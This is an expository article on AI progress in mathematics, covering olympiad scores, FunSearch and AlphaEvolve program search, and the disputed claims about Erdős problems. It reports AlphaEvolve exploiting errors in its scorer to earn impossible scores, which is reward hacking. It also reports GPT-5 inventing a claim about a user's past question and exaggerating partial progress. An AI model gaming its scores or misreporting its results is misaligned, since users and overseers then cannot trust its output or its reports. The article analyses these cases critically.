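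Greg Burnham, who writes for Epoch AI, had given AlphaProof a 70% chance of winning gold, mostly because the problems might happen to suit it. He gave only a 5% chance that a language model would either produce a creative solution or solve Problem 3 or 6. The models did solve Problem 3, although it was unusually easy for a Problem 3.

The best-known forecast was a public bet between two researchers on AI risk. Paul Christiano expected AI to improve fairly smoothly, while Eliezer Yudkowsky expected more abrupt jumps. In his February 2022 post *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano recorded the chance each of them gave an AI of winning olympiad gold by 2025 under the contest's time limits. He put it below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. Yudkowsky won, but neither man had thought the event likely. Assuming the figures were exactly 8% and 16%, a neutral observer should double the odds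 of Yudkowsky's view over Christiano's, which makes the result modest evidence about a large disagreement. The bet also didn't specify what kind of system had to win, so the result is no evidence about which of them understood the role of general-purpose models.

### Perfect scores in 2026

The 2026 olympiad took place in Shanghai, with 666 contestants from 117 countries. Seven contestants scored the full 42 out of 42. Two Chinese companies said afterwards that their systems had also scored 42: Huawei with Celia, and Xiaohongshu (known in English as RedNote) with dots-note-3.0. According to Chen (2026), in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, dots-note-3.0 is the lightest of a family of three models.

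The 2026 paper appears to have had two hard problems. British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026) gives the gold threshold as 29, six points lower than in 2025. One member of the British team got full marks, but none of the other five scored more than one point on Problem 3 or Problem 6. Papers vary too much from year to year for a precise comparison, but it is hard to attribute these perfect scores to an easy paper.

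The companies received the problems after the contestants had finished and had to submit solutions within a set time, according to The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026). Xiaohongshu said that the organisers graded its solutions and that the rules prohibited human intervention. The ban covered giving hints, editing answers and choosing between several solutions, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *نموذجا ذكاء اصطناعي صينيان يحلّان مسائل أولمبياد الرياضيات بلا خطأ* (2026). These rules address some of the complaints of 2025. But the account of the grading comes largely from the companies, which have not published enough about their computing or number of attempts for outsiders to compare the systems.

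Other reported perfect scores are weaker evidence than scores from the olympiad's own markers. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the 2025 paper to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and reported 42 points for all four. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) says that agents based on Anthropic's Claude marked the answers. A language model can miss a gap in a proof, and Claude was also marking an entry from its own maker.

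### What a contest problem leaves untested

Even a perfect score leaves much of what makes research difficult untested. Contestants know that every problem has a solution that a talented teenager can find and write down in a few hours. If an approach grows very long or seems to need an unfamiliar theory, they have good reason to try another. Someone working on an open conjecture has no such guide, because the conjecture may be false, its proof may depend on ideas nobody has had yet, and an approach that looks hopeless after a month may be the right one.

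The mathematician Daniel Litt (quoted in Willison, 2025) compares the hour and a half contestants get per problem with the months or years that good research takes. He suspects that the obstacles models face in research, such as difficulty planning over long periods, staying consistent and working without clear rewards, also keep them from doing many other jobs. A proof that fits into one contest session tests these abilities only slightly.

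The contest committee also sets the exact statement of each problem. In Problem 6, contestants must find the smallest number of tiles on a particular grid, so they don't have to decide whether tiles are worth studying or whether we would learn more from another question. In research, the statement often changes as the proof develops, as it did when Colton studied drawings of divisors.

A model can also get full marks by combining standard techniques well, as in Problem 3, without adding anything to mathematics. That skill may not be enough for research. Asharq Al-Awsat's report on the 2026 contest mentions a study in which every advanced model tested scored below 10% on 25 private research problems.

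## Program search with an automatic score

Apparently no language model at the 2025 olympiad found the arrangement of 2112 tiles that Problem 6 asks for. According to *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026), AlphaEvolve later found it. This system, which Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025, repeatedly rewrites computer programs and keeps the ones whose output scores best. It doesn't write proofs, so it couldn't solve the other half of the problem, which is to show that fewer tiles are impossible. But systems of this kind have also beaten published records on open questions, and because their procedure is so limited, they are the best evidence that narrow systems can make discoveries.

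### How FunSearch builds cap sets

AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch, appeared in *Nature* in December 2023. Its best-known result concerns cap sets. A cap set is a collection of lists of n digits, each digit being 0, 1 or 2, that contains no line. Three different lists form a line if, in every position, their digits are all the same or all different. The problem is to find the largest cap set for each n. The card game Set, which according to Scientific American inspired such problems, is the case n = 4, because each card has four features (shape, colour, shading and number of symbols) and each feature has three possible values.

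For n = 1, the only three lists form a line, so the largest cap set has two members. For n = 2, the lists 00, 01, 10 and 11 form a cap set, because without a 2, no position can have three different digits. Each of the other five lists completes a line with two of these, as 22 does with 00 and 11. Four is the largest possible size for n = 2. Mathematicians know the exact maximum only up to n = 6.

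Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues wrote most of the cap-set program themselves, as they explain in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023). A simplified version follows.

```python
def build_cap_set(n):
    chosen = []
    for v in sorted(all_lists(n), key=priority, reverse=True):
        if not makes_line(v, chosen):
            chosen.append(v)
    return chosen
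```

The program goes through the lists in order of priority and adds each one unless it would complete a line. The result is always a cap set, and its size is the score. Only the function `priority`, which assigns a number to each list, evolves. At the start, it gives every list the same number. If the program takes tied lists in numerical order, it picks exactly the lists without a 2, which gives a cap set of size 4 for n = 2 and 256 for n = 8.

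In each round, FunSearch puts two earlier versions of `priority` in a prompt, the worse one first, followed by the header of a third version with no body. A language model writes the third version, often by combining or adjusting the other two. An evaluator then runs the program with the new function and discards it if it exceeds the time or memory limits or produces invalid output. Otherwise, the program joins the population from which FunSearch draws the next pair.

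FunSearch favours programs with high scores but doesn't always choose the best. It groups programs that have the same scores and picks a group with probability proportional to e^(s/T), where s is the group's score and T is a temperature. If T were 10, a group that scored 16 points more than another would be about five times as likely to be picked. Within a group, FunSearch favours shorter programs. It also divides the population into "islands", so that one promising but limited idea can't take over the whole population. Every four hours it empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each with a top program from one of the remaining islands.

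For n = 8, FunSearch found a cap set with 512 members, while the previous record was 496. The old record came from a complicated method of combining smaller cap sets, and nobody had given FunSearch that method. Only four of 140 runs reached 512, and the results required about a million samples from the language model.

A related result shows how people can build on such a program. The size of the largest cap set grows roughly like Cⁿ, and mathematicians want to know C. FunSearch first raised the lower bound on C from 2.2180 to 2.2184 by evolving a recipe for combining small cap sets into large ones. The researchers read the program and noticed that it treated the coordinates symmetrically, in four groups of three. They then restricted the search to recipes with similar symmetry, which made larger cases manageable, and the bound rose to 2.2202. Most of the gain therefore came after people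 had understood the program. The best upper bound is much higher, at 2.756.

### AlphaEvolve and the 67 problems

AlphaEvolve can evolve whole files with hundreds of lines of code, whereas FunSearch evolves one function of up to 20 lines. It also needs thousands of samples from its language model, Gemini, instead of millions. One of its first results concerned the kissing number, the maximum number of spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. For circles in the plane, this number is six. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve raised the best known lower bound from 592 to 593.

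*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, November 2025) reports the results of trying AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. The team, which included Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner, usually asked for a program that searches for a good construction rather than one that writes it down directly. The program had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, and started from the best construction found so far. One slow call to the language model can then produce a program that quickly searches through millions of candidates.

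One of the 67 problems involves finding sets of whole numbers that have many more differences than sums. The set U = {0, 1, 3} has six sums (0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6) and seven differences (the whole numbers from −3 to 3). An earlier theorem turns any such set into a lower bound on an exponent θ that mathematicians want to know:

θ ≥ 1 + log(|U − U| / |U + U|) / log(2 · max U + 1)

Here |U − U| is the number of differences, |U + U| the number of sums, and max U the largest member. For {0, 1, 3} the right-hand side is 1 + log(7/6)/log 7, or about 1.079. AlphaEvolve's task was to find a set that makes this value as large as possible. The previous record was 1.14465. AlphaEvolve reached 1.1479 with a set of 2,003 numbers, and 1.1584 with a set of 54,265. Other researchers then raised the bound to 1.173050 and 1.173077 by methods closer to the older mathematical constructions.

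AlphaEvolve improved slightly on the best known result for 23 of the 67 problems, equalled it for 36 and fell short on eight, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). The 36 include problems that were already solved, which the team used as tests. Some of AlphaEvolve's successes were closer to recall than to discovery. On some classical inequalities, it guessed the right function, such as a bell curve, within an iteration or two, which Georgiev and colleagues attribute to the language model recognising the problem.

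The 23 improvements are new but small. Gómez-Serrano told Quanta Magazine that an expert could have obtained any one of them in a few months, while his team, who often weren't experts in the field, needed a day or two per problem. Tao warned in the same article that successes with current models are scattered among "a big sea of unreported failures". This study is more informative than most because it also lists the failures.

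Several of the records have since been broken. One problem asks how closely a function, when combined with itself in a certain way, can resemble a flat block, with 1 as a perfect score. AlphaEvolve raised the record from 0.88922 to 0.8962 in a quick experiment. Boyer and Li independently reached 0.901564 with standard gradient-based optimisation methods. When the team then let AlphaEvolve run for longer, it also began to use gradients and reached 0.961. AlphaEvolve also found better ways to pack 11 and 12 hexagons into a larger one, and Johann Schellhorn refined them after noticing that its final construction was not completely symmetric. The method also works without Google's software. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system that equals or beats AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

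### Programs that exploit the score

Selection favours programs that score well, whether or not the score measures what the user wanted. Georgiev and colleagues call the result a "cheating phenomenon". In the first problem they tried, AlphaEvolve had to propose a function, and the scorer estimated some integrals of that function numerically. AlphaEvolve always ended up with a highly irregular function that got an impossibly high score because of errors in the estimates.

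For example, suppose a scorer estimates the area under a curve from its height at 100 evenly spaced points. A curve that is zero everywhere except for a very thin spike at each of those points has almost no area, but the scorer's estimate will be large.

The team fixed this on similar problems by allowing only step functions with steps of a fixed width, which leave no gaps to exploit. For another problem, they used both a fast scorer, which made rounding errors, and a slower one that calculated with exact fractions. Users can also check the final construction separately, however the search found it, for example by counting the sums and differences of 54,265 numbers on any computer.

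Even an accurate score can mislead when the question is about arbitrarily large cases. AlphaEvolve found sets of numbers that seemed to improve on a known growth rate in a problem about sums and products. After analysing the sets, the researchers concluded that the improvement appeared only because the tested sets were relatively small, and that it would disappear for larger ones.

### Why it finds constructions and not general proofs

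Program search needs a score that improves gradually. If the score for the kissing problem depended only on whether 593 spheres fit, nearly every attempt would fail, and a near miss would score the same as a hopeless arrangement. So the researchers allowed the spheres to overlap. With spheres of radius 1, each pair whose centres are a distance d < 2 apart adds a penalty of 2 − d, and the search tries to reduce the total. Once the total is below about 10⁻²⁰, a mathematical argument shows that an exact arrangement without overlaps exists nearby.

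It is much harder to give partial credit for a proof. Romera-Paredes and colleagues place theorem-proving outside FunSearch's scope for this reason. An argument may look nearly complete when its one missing step is impossible. (AlphaProof addresses this by training a network to estimate how many steps remain.)

Scoring examples also doesn't prove general statements. An arrangement of 593 spheres proves that the kissing number in 11 dimensions is at least 593. Showing that 594 spheres can't fit requires an argument about every possible arrangement, and the best upper bound is 868. A single example can refute a general conjecture. Georgiev and colleagues looked for counterexamples to several famous conjectures and found none, which is at most weak evidence that those conjectures are true.

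The search can still suggest what to prove. In one problem about the roots of polynomials, the researchers thought they knew exactly which pairs of constants made an inequality true. They expected AlphaEvolve to find a polynomial that violated it for every other pair, but for some pairs it found none. They then realised they had overlooked a consequence of assuming that the roots add up to zero. They conjectured two sharper inequalities, and the mathematician Tang later proved both.

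Other AI systems can sometimes supply the proof. A Kakeya set contains a line in every direction, and AlphaEvolve found small ones in a three-dimensional space with finitely many points. Gemini Deep Think proved a formula for the size of the sets in one such family, and AlphaProof translated the proof into Lean. In four dimensions the proof was too hard for AlphaProof, so people checked it by hand.

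### A narrow loop around a general-purpose model

People chose nearly all the problems, although at least one came from a literature search based on Gemini. They also wrote the scorers and often supplied part of the approach. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve always did much better when the user was an expert on the problem. One task was to find a long sequence of plus and minus ones whose sums along evenly spaced positions all stay small. AlphaEvolve reached a length of 200 unaided and 380 after a hint about the form of the sequence, while the best possible length is 1,160. Setting up a problem took a few hours on average, but learning to do it well can take much longer. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months finding the constraints and scores that best guided AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions.

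People may also be the ones who notice what is interesting in a program's output. Quanta Magazine describes how Jordan Ellenberg, Geordie Williamson and others used AlphaEvolve to study ways of shuffling a deck of cards. They asked for collections of shuffles that scored high on a certain measure of complexity, and got about 50 lines of code. Ellenberg saw that the code shrank to about five lines when the number of cards was a power of 2. The group discovered that the shuffles in those cases form a high-dimensional cube, which nobody had asked for or known was there.

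All these searches relied on constant feedback from the scorer. The records are certainly new, since a program can't have copied a construction that beats every published one, but their importance is more debatable. Georgiev and colleagues think AlphaEvolve excels at finding constructions that were already within reach of current mathematics but took too much time and effort to find, and that it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need deep new insights.

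FunSearch and AlphaEvolve are only partly narrow systems. Their loop of rewriting and scoring can do only a narrow kind of task, but it works across different subjects. FunSearch also found better rules for packing items into bins, and *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists data-centre scheduling and circuit design among AlphaEvolve's uses. The language models inside the loop are broader. AlphaEvolve uses Gemini, a general-purpose model, and FunSearch used Codey, a version of Google's general-purpose PaLM 2 with extra training on code. Neither model was specially trained on the problems.

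How much the model's breadth contributes seems to depend on the problem. Older evolutionary programs changed code at random, using operations that people had to design for each problem. A language model instead uses what it has learned about how people write code. Romera-Paredes and colleagues found that the choice of model made little difference as long as it was trained on enough code. They describe the model as a source of varied programs "with occasionally interesting ideas". With AlphaEvolve, a cheap model beat the published record on one fairly simple problem for a few dollars, although it needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one. On a harder problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions.

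Codey was a 2023 language model for writing code, and its suggestions were useful only because an evaluator discarded most of them. These facts weigh against crediting Codey with general intelligence, which a defender of the necessity claim could do here, as with AlphaProof.

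## The October 2025 claims about Erdős problems already solved in print

AlphaEvolve's record constructions had to be new, but a correct proof may repeat one found decades earlier. In October 2025, a successful literature search embarrassed OpenAI because finding old proofs was confused with producing new ones.

The search concerned the Erdős problems, questions that Paul Erdős posed across his more than 1,500 papers. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, began collecting them on a website. By the end of October 2025 the site listed 1,105 problems, 685 of them as open.

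### From "listed as open" to "previously unsolved"

One evening that October, Mehtaab Sawhney of Columbia University was browsing Bloom's site and stopped at Problem 339. It concerns a set A of whole numbers such that every large enough number is a sum of at most r members of A. The question is whether the sums of exactly r different members must make up a non-vanishing share of all whole numbers. Sawhney said in Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* that some of the open problems looked too approachable. In the past, he had found solutions to such problems by searching Google for long enough. This time he gave GPT-5 Pro a screenshot of the page, and its first answer pointed him to a published solution. *Problem #339*, a copy of Bloom's entry, credits the solution to Hegyvári, Hennecart and Plagne, who published it in 2003.

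Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI announced this on 11 October. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025), he called the model "superhuman at literature search" and wrote that it had "solved" (his quotation marks) the problem "by realizing it had been solved 20 years ago".

Sawhney then contacted Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI, and together they had GPT-5 search for solutions to every open problem on the site. Sellke posted that "we found solutions to 10 Erdős problems that were listed as open" and that GPT-5 had found significant partial progress on 11 others. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, instead wrote that "GPT-5 just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". He added that it had "made progress on 11 others" and that they "have all been open for decades."

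To "find a solution" can mean to locate one or to devise one, and Sellke's sentence is true if it means locate. Weil turned Sellke's description of how a website listed the problems into a claim that they had been unsolved. That made Weil's sentence false in either sense, because solutions had already been published.

On 17 October, Bloom called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation" and explained, "GPT-5 found references, which solved these problems, that I personally was unaware of." Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the episode "embarrassing", and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote, "Hoisted by their own GPTards." Both men worked for competitors of OpenAI, but their criticism had merit.

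Weil deleted his post. Bubeck, who had made a similar claim that Friday and said the next day that people had misunderstood him, deleted his too. In a longer post the following week, quoted in Marcus's *Erdosgate*, Bubeck conceded that he had "created a lot of unnecessary confusion" and that the moment "calls for a more serious tone". He was apologizing more for the wording than for the claim. Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies, wrote that he knew nobody who believed Bubeck's retreat. But Bubeck had said publicly a week before his claim that GPT-5 was finding old papers, so carelessness seems more likely than deception.

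Some of the criticism was also inaccurate. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had taken answers from the internet and "regurgitated them as its own", but GPT-5 had supplied the references, and people had credited it with the proofs.

Sawhney and Sellke later wrote up the results for *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025). Their account lists partial progress on 10 problems instead of 11, because for the other, GPT-5 had only helped to correct a misprint. One of the 10 full solutions, for Problem 883, answers only the second of the problem's two parts.

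### What "open" means

Bloom explains in a disclaimer on his site's problem pages that "open" means he knows of no paper that solves the problem, and that he may have missed some literature. Sawhney and Sellke add that, in practice, the label roughly means that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution and failed to find one.

Even a diligent curator will miss solutions. Many Erdős problems have few consequences for the rest of mathematics, so a solution may attract little notice and hardly any citations. As a graduate student, Sawhney spent time on Problem 490 and recommended it to other students before he found a paper that had already solved it. The paper's title, "On a problem of P. Erdős", was too general to identify the problem. Forgotten solutions were also turning up before GPT-5. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems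 Are Falling to AI* reports that 111 problems went from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, some of them years after they had been solved.

Whether a problem counts as solved can also be a judgement. In a discussion that Huschenbeth (2026) started with *Open Erdös Problems Milestone*, Bloom gave the example of a proof that covers all large whole numbers and leaves a finite computation for the rest. He wrote that whether such a proof counts as a solution is somewhat a matter of taste.

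### A question from 1958 and an answer from 1961

Problem 1043 was among the ten, and its history shows how people can lose track of an answer. The problem concerns polynomials f with leading coefficient 1. For each f, consider the set of points z in the complex plane where |f(z)| ≤ 1. In 1958, Erdős and his co-authors asked whether there is always a straight line on which the projection, or shadow, of this set has length at most 2.

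Simple cases suggest that you can. For f(z) = z, the region is a disc of radius 1, whose shadow has length 2 on every line. For f(z) = z² − 1, the region is a figure of eight on its side, whose shadow has length 2√2 (about 2.83) on the horizontal axis but only 1 on the vertical axis.

But f(z) = z⁵ − 1 shows that the answer is no. Its region has five petals that meet at the centre, and their tips form a regular pentagon, each 2^(1/5) ≈ 1.149 from the centre. Because the petals meet, the region's shadow has no gaps and is at least as long as the pentagon's. The pentagon's shortest shadow equals its height, 1.149 × (1 + cos 36°) ≈ 2.08.

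In 1961, Pommerenke published a stronger counterexample, whose shadow on every line is longer than 2.386. He started from a five-armed star and used a theorem that a polynomial's region can be made as close to such a star as you like. So this problem had been open for three years rather than decades.

The 1958 paper posed this question along with 15 others, and Pommerenke solved several of them. He dealt with this one in a brief remark between two theorems, identifying it only as "Problem 10a". The reviewer for MathSciNet, a standard database of summaries of mathematical papers, didn't mention the remark. Most of the work behind it was in another of Pommerenke's papers, published in German in 1959. GPT-5 found the remark, then translated and explained the German proofs so that Sawhney and Sellke could check them.

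### What the search achieved

The match between Problem 515 and a published result was less obvious. The problem concerns entire functions, which are given by power series that converge everywhere. The question is whether every such function f that is not a polynomial has a path to infinity along which the integral of |f(z)|^(−λ) is finite for every λ > 0. For f(z) = eᶻ, the positive real axis is such a path, because the integral of e^(−λx) from 0 to infinity is 1/λ.

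A 1984 paper contains the general answer but mentions neither Erdős nor his question. It is about integrals of e^(−F), where F is a subharmonic function, meaning that its value at the centre of any circle is at most its average around the circle. Setting F = λ log|f| connects these integrals to his question, since this F is subharmonic and e^(−F) is then |f|^(−λ). But log|f| falls to minus infinity wherever f is zero, so the theorem applies only if the paper's definition of "subharmonic" allows that. It does, and GPT-5 pointed Sawhney and Sellke to the passages that show this.

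GPT-5 also made a small deduction of its own on Problem 750, which asks about large sets of points in a graph that have no edges between them. It found a paper about large bipartite subgraphs, whose points split into two groups with no edges inside either group. The larger group is therefore a set of the required kind. This was partial progress on the problem. Sawhney and Sellke call the deduction easy, but an ordinary search engine couldn't have made it.

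They conclude that GPT-5 applied "a genuine understanding of mathematics". A friend of Marcus compared the achievement to telling your girlfriend that you have figured something out when you just googled it. The comparison is a fair criticism of Weil's post, but it underrates the search. To find a paper with Google, you need the right phrase, and in a case like Problem 515 knowing that phrase is most of the difficulty. Whether to call this skill understanding matters less here than its result, a list of references that people could check.

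Bubeck later said that the point was "not about AIs discovering new results on their own" but about helping researchers navigate and connect what people already know, which seems about right. Terence Tao similarly thought that AI's most immediate value in mathematics was in speeding up tedious work such as literature searches, according to The Decoder.

The references were generally accurate. Sawhney and Sellke saw no case in which GPT-5 invented a reference, though it sometimes exaggerated partial progress. They didn't measure how many published solutions it missed, and it probably missed some. In January 2026 a team led by Google DeepMind reported old solutions to nine more problems on the site. One of them, for Problem 1089, was an offhand remark in a 1981 paper whose author apparently didn't know that it answered one of Erdős's questions.

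GPT-5 discovered none of the ten solutions, so they give no evidence on whether discovery needs general intelligence. But the search shows that very wide reading, which a narrow theorem prover lacks, can be useful in research.

### Problem 333 at Christmas

Two months later, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price made a similar mistake while trying to find new proofs. The friends, both in their early twenties, had been giving batches of Erdős problems to GPT-5.2. Early on Christmas morning, Barreto posted a proof for Problem 333 on Bloom's site. He wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, this was "the first case of an LLM fully autonomously resolving an Erdős problem" that humans had not already resolved.

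A set B is a basis for a set A if every member of A is the sum of two members of B. For example, the 19 numbers 0 to 9 and 10, 20, …, 90 form a basis for the whole numbers up to 99. In the same way, about 2√N numbers are enough for the whole numbers up to N. A set is sparse if its share of the whole numbers up to N shrinks towards zero as N grows. Problem 333 asks whether every sparse set has a basis whose size up to N is negligible compared with √N.

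A few hours after Barreto's post, another user pointed out that Erdős had already settled the question. The answer follows from a theorem in Erdős and Newman's *Bases for Sets of Integers* (1977), which states that most sets of n numbers up to N need a basis with more than n/log N or √N/2 members, whichever is smaller. For example, most sets of 7,000 numbers up to a million need a basis of more than 500 members, even though they contain less than one per cent of the numbers in that range.

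The proof is a counting argument. A basis with m members has at most m² different sums, and it works only for sets made up entirely of those sums. If m is small, there are too few bases of that size to cover most of the sets. As N grows, n/N can tend to zero while the basis still needs √N/2 members. Combining such finite sets into an infinite one gives a negative answer to Problem 333.

*Problem #333*, a copy of Bloom's entry, notes that Erdős and his co-author Graham seem to have overlooked this consequence themselves, even though the answer was in Erdős's own paper. It is understandable that two young enthusiasts missed it too. Barreto admitted the mistake and wrote that having "fallen for this twice now" was "quite gut-wrenching." He asked the site's members to search the literature on open problems more thoroughly.

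The mistake was different from Weil's. In October GPT-5 had returned papers, and Weil described them as new solutions. At Christmas, GPT-5.2 had written an argument of its own, and the error was to think that nobody had settled the question before. (Barreto and Price went on to solve Problem 728 with GPT-5.2 Pro in January, and nobody found an earlier solution.)

### Checking whether a proof is new

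No proof assistant could have caught either mistake. Lean would accept a correct proof for Problem 333 whether or not Erdős and Newman had published one. A mathematician has to check for novelty separately, and it is harder to establish than correctness because no literature search can rule out an earlier proof.

The person asking the question may also have no sign that the proof is old. Bubeck and colleagues include as "a cautionary tale" the experience of Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan, who asked GPT-5 about a problem in coding theory they had been curious about for years. The problem is equivalent to finding the smallest number of graphs on the same n points such that, for any group of two or more points, at least one graph has an odd number of edges inside the group.

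For three points, a single triangle works, since any two points have one edge between them and all three points have three edges, both odd numbers. For four points, one graph is not enough, because it would need an edge between every pair, giving six edges among all four points, an even number.

GPT-5 first answered emphatically that the number was about n. It even produced a false claim that one of the two had asked the question online and received that answer. When they challenged it, it gave an elegant and correct proof that you need at least n/2 graphs, rounded down. They then found a construction showing that this number is enough. They learned only afterwards that Noga Alon had published the exact answer nearly three years earlier, with the same proof of the lower bound. When someone asked GPT-5 Pro the question in a new conversation, it cited Alon's paper.

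Guruswami and Gopalan concluded that GPT-5 had reproduced Alon's proof without recognising its source. This is the most likely explanation, but the proof is short and applies a classical theorem, so a model might also have found it independently. The conversation alone can't show which happened. The same uncertainty affects many later announcements. Epoch AI wrote in September 2026 that it is often unclear how much of a solution was already in the literature, and so in the model's training data.

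A sound check therefore has to cover the argument as well as the statement. It should start with the paper that posed the question, the papers that cite it and the poser's other work, where the answer to Problem 333 was. It should also include more general theorems and versions in the vocabulary of other fields, as with Problem 515. Language models are good at this kind of search, so it makes sense to ask several of them in fresh conversations, first whether anyone has proved the statement and then whether anyone has used the main idea of the proof.

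After the October episode, Bloom, Tao and others began posting literature searches that had found no earlier solution. Sawhney and Sellke call such a search a "soft certificate" that a solution is unlikely to be in print, though it can still miss a paper that isn't online. Neel Somani used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 281, and The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* quotes Tao calling it "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of an AI solving an open problem. A contributor to Bloom's site then noticed that a little-known theorem by Rogers, apparently not available online, immediately reduces the problem to a result that Davenport and Erdős had proved in 1936. The model's proof was different from the older one, so it may well be new even though the answer followed from known results.

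Mathematicians also can't always rely on their memory of their own work. For a test called First Proof, 11 mathematicians chose questions whose answers they had found but not yet published, and tried them on language models to check that no solutions were available. One question came from the Fields medallist Martin Hairer, who had overlooked a partial proof on his own website. The Wayback Machine, which archives old web pages, had kept a copy.

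So a check also needs specialists who know the literature, and time for them to object. For Problem 333, they objected within a few hours because Barreto had posted his proof where they would see it. The announcement should include what the search found as well as what it didn't. Tao did this for Problem 728 when he wrote that nobody had found the result itself in the literature, but that people had found similar results with similar proofs.

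## Success rates on open and unpublished problems

Even when a proof is correct and new, the announcement rarely includes how many other problems the same people gave the same model without success. Since January 2026, a few studies have reported that number. Success rates on open problems in these studies range from under 1% to about 9%. The best systems did far better on problems that mathematicians had solved but not yet published.

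### Gemini and the 700 open Erdős problems

From 2 to 9 December 2025, Google DeepMind ran an agent called Aletheia on the 700 problems that Bloom's site then listed as open. Aletheia uses Gemini Deep Think to write solutions in ordinary language and to check them. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports how many answers passed each stage.

| Stage | Problems left |
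|---|---|
| Listed as open | 700 |
| Aletheia's own checker judged the answer possibly correct | 212 |
| Mathematicians could give a definite verdict | 200 |
| The mathematics was correct | 63 |
| The answer addressed the question Erdős meant | 13 |
| The answer was new | 4 |

The largest surprise is that only 13 of the 63 valid answers settled the intended question. The other 50 settled a different question, often a trivial one, because a term was ambiguous or the problem statement contained a mistake. The team had too few experts to read every answer, so it relied on the checker to discard the remaining 488, and a few of those may be correct.

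Nine of the 13 turned out to have older solutions. Aletheia found the published solution itself in five cases. In the other four, it wrote a correct solution and people later found an earlier one. The four new results fully solve Problems 652 and 1051 and solve one part each of Problems 654 and 1040. The success rate for new results is therefore 0.6%, or 0.3% counting only full solutions.

The split between new and old solutions has changed over time. Feng and colleagues at one stage counted nine new solutions. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) gives five new and eight old, while the February version of Feng and colleagues' paper gives four new and nine old. The number of new solutions fell each time because of what people found in the literature, not because of errors in the proofs. Feng and colleagues call their classification "at best, an upper bound on novelty".

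*From Solvers to Research* also warns against treating 13 out of 700 as a success rate for proofs, because the figure combines proving results with finding existing papers and assumes that every problem labelled "open" was unsolved. Counting only the four new results fixes the first flaw. The second makes little difference unless many more of the 700 have forgotten solutions, because the rate is still 0.6% after removing the nine problems known to have been solved already.

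The new results were also minor. Feng and colleagues judge that none of the four would make a research paper by itself, and that some are at the level of student exercises for anyone who knows the literature. Problem 652 follows immediately from published theorems. They rate Problem 1051 highest, but call even that one only "slightly non-trivial". It asks whether the sum 1/(a₁a₂) + 1/(a₂a₃) + … must be irrational when the whole numbers a₁, a₂, … grow fast enough. Mathematicians later worked with Aletheia and Gemini to extend the result into a paper.

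### Problem 728 and its carries

Barreto and Price's solution to Problem 728, from January 2026, is an example of a new but modest result. The problem is about factorials, such as 5! = 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. Suppose that a!·b! divides n!·(a + b − n)!, and that a and b both lie between fixed fractions of n, which excludes some trivial cases. Erdős asked whether a + b can exceed n by more than a constant multiple of log n in infinitely many cases, and Barreto and Price showed that it can.

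The proof begins by choosing a = m, b = m + k and n = 2m, so that a + b exceeds n by k. Write C(r, s) for the number of ways to choose s things from r. After cancelling factorials, the condition becomes

C(m + k, k) divides C(2m, m).

When k = 2, the condition holds for m = 5, because C(7, 2) = 21 divides C(10, 5) = 252. It fails for m = 4, because C(6, 2) = 15 is divisible by 3 and C(8, 4) = 70 is not, so 15 does not divide 70.

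A nineteenth-century theorem by Ernst Kummer explains the difference. The number of times a prime p divides C(2m, m) equals the number of carries when you add m to itself in base p. In base 3, the number 4 is written 11, and 11 + 11 = 22 has no carries, so 3 does not divide C(8, 4) = 70. The number 5 is written 12, and 12 + 12 = 101 has two carries, so 3 divides C(10, 5) = 252 exactly twice.

The number m should therefore produce many carries in every small prime base. Most large numbers do, since roughly half their digits are big enough to cause a carry. The power of p dividing C(m + k, k) is also at most the highest power of p dividing any one of the numbers m + 1, …, m + k, and numbers divisible by a high power of p are rare. Primes above 2k always meet the condition, because if such a prime divides one of those k numbers, the final digits of m in that base are large enough to supply the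 necessary carries. When k is a constant multiple of log m, a counting argument shows that only a minority of numbers m fail for at least one smaller prime. For every sufficiently large M, some m between M and 2M therefore works.

Barreto, who is also one of Feng's co-authors, stresses that the argument closely follows earlier human work. Feng and colleagues trace it to Carl Pomerance, who had studied the divisors of C(2m, m). *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes the problem as open but minor, and says it was solved with known methods.

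GPT-5.2 Pro found the proof, and Barreto verified it with Aristotle, Harmonic's Lean system. The two friends contributed persistence and prompting. According to Quanta Magazine, they had noticed that GPT-5.2 made little progress when told that nobody knew the answer, so they made problems sound easier than they were. Price also pasted each solution into a new conversation, asked the model to check it, and repeated this until the result looked sound. He says he doesn't know enough mathematics to verify the final proofs himself.

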